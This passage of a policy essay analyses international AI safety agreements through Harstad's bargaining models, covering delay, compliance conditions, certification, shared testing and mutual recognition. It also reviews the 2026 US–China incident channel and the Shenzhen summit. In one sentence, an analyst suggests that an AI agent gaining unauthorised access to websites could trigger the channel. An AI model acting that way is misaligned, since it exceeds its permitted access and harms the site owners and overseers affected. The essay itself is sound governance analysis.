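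Fast progress could still make delay more harmful for two reasons. Much of the danger may fall on countries outside the talks, whose losses give the negotiators no reason to hurry and don't make B's reluctance any more believable. Governments also can't always choose how long to wait. If they can settle the agreement only at an annual summit, a country that holds out has to wait a year for the next one, and an agreement that loses 10% of its remaining value each month will have lost 72% by then.

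The case for a common standard is strongest for the security of model weights. The best level of protection probably differs little between countries, so they would lose little by adopting the same one. Countries don't need an agreement about how hospitals check doses, because the harm from a wrong dose stays local.

A uniform rule that countries adopt quickly may be a bad one. Suppose the rushed standard in the example relies on a test that developers soon learn to pass without making their models safer, and the two countries lose 5 points as a result. The uniform standard was 1.5 points better than tailored duties, so it loses that advantage if the chance of such a mistake is above 30%. The mistake could also last, since any country that benefits from the old rule can veto a new one.

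An expiry date would limit the damage. It may also speed up the first agreement, because countries have less reason to fight over terms that will soon lapse. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon explains that when countries care a lot about the future, they are more likely to keep an agreement, because they would lose later cooperation by breaking it. But they also bargain harder over its terms, because they will have to live with them for longer.

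Short agreements can discourage countries from investing in testing. A country that builds a good testing institute can meet a strict standard more cheaply, so the others will ask more of it in the next round. A country that expects this has less reason to build the institute. Harstad therefore finds that long agreements encourage this kind of investment. Countries could sign a long agreement that lets a majority of them amend its technical parts. They might all accept such a rule before they know which amendments will hurt them, though a country that later lost a vote could still refuse to comply.

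### Keeping the agreement

Without a world government, each country has to find it worthwhile to keep its promises. In Harstad's basic model, a country that breaks the agreement saves the cost of its own contribution, but if the others notice, they stop contributing too. When members contribute what is best for the group, a country complies if

q ≥ 1/δ − 1,

where q is the probability that the others notice a breach, and δ (delta) is the value the country puts on a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now. With δ at 0.9, an 11% chance of detection is enough. With δ at 0.6, it has to be 67%, and with δ below 0.5 even certain detection would not be enough.

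By inference, rivalry over AI could make agreements fragile. A government that believes the next few months will decide who leads will put little value on later cooperation, so an agreement would hold only if others were very likely to catch it cheating. Detection seems difficult, since the Medicare breach was discovered only through OpenAI's own records, which a foreign government would not have had.

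The same model predicts that agreements stay small. With Harstad's formulas and the simplest numbers, a third country gains 4 points by joining and loses 4, so it is no better or worse off. A fourth would gain 6 and lose 7.5, so it would rather stay outside and benefit from what the other three do. Harstad notes that many real agreements have more members than this, which suggests that the basic model leaves something out. Small membership would also weaken rules on frontier models less than rules on carbon dioxide, because developers in a few countries build most of these models.

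### Forms an agreement could take

Countries could cooperate on AI safety without creating an authority above themselves. The arrangements below differ in how much they would standardize, and how they would apply to frontier AI is partly inference.

| Arrangement | What is common | What stays local | How others could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of jurisdictions | Minimum standards for a country's oversight of AI | The laws and agencies that apply them | An international body examines each country's oversight |
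| Shared testing methods | Test tasks and ways of marking the answers | The pass mark, and what follows from a failure | Other institutes repeat the test if they have access to the model |
| Mutual recognition | A promise to accept one another's approvals or test results | Each country's own standard and procedure | Countries review one another's regulators and can withdraw recognition |
| US–China dialogue | A forum and a channel for reporting incidents | All binding rules | Neither government has published a method |

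Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed the first arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or individual models, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how countries oversee air safety. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could refuse to export specialised chips to them.

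These trade restrictions could make a larger agreement possible. In the example above, a fourth country loses 1.5 points by joining, so it would join if staying out cost it more than that in lost trade. Certification also lets each government use local knowledge to decide how to reach the standard. But trade bans cost importers money too, and banning products from a country with major AI developers would be expensive. Members might therefore certify such a country despite weak oversight, and anyone relying on the certificate would then overestimate that oversight.

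Shared testing methods require much less of governments. The network of safety institutes, whose joint tests found large differences between languages, could publish a method that any regulator may adopt. Country A could require a higher score than country B for use in its hospitals, and developers would still have to run only one set of tests. Countries don't need to bargain over the burden, so they have little reason to delay. But a common measurement doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. Neither the United States nor China took part in the network's joint tests of agents, so the method would also need support from the two countries that matter most.

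Mutual recognition means that a product one country has approved may be sold in another without a new approval. The EU has long used this principle for many goods. For frontier AI, it would save the most work where countries would otherwise repeat the same expensive tests, such as those for weapons knowledge. But developers could then seek approval wherever it is easiest to get. A country would also learn little from a foreign approval about whether a model can read clinical notes in the local language. It could avoid both problems by accepting foreign test results while keeping its own pass mark and rules for hospitals.

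### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, which addresses their shared interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two sides described the agreement in similar terms, except that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where China wrote "AI". They also planned an exchange on risks and benefits in November. An investor quoted in the article said the channel's value would depend on whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end.

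In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says such a channel would first require each government to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do so. The United States has not met the first condition because so far only state law requires such reports, and a single state can't represent the country in dealings with China.

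Expectations about the threshold also differed. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. An intrusion like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

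Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told reporters the next day that the two had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would contain, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

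The most specific result concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether a person had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation, so q for this promise is probably very low.

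News reports of the summit describe talks between the leaders but mention no separate session of the dialogue. They don't say whether the incident channel is in operation or whether the two sides exchanged good practice in testing models, as Bessent had expected. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

One explanation for this slow progress, based on Harstad's model, is that each government holds back to get better terms. Simpler explanations also fit. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.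 The two governments also disagree about who should make global rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while Trump opposes global regulation altogether.

Their agreement also depends heavily on the two leaders. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office. Harstad shows that an elected government may prefer an agreement that its opponents would abandon, because voters who want to keep it then have a reason to re-elect the government. A reporting duty in each country's own law would be harder for a successor to drop, and it would supply reports for the incident channel.
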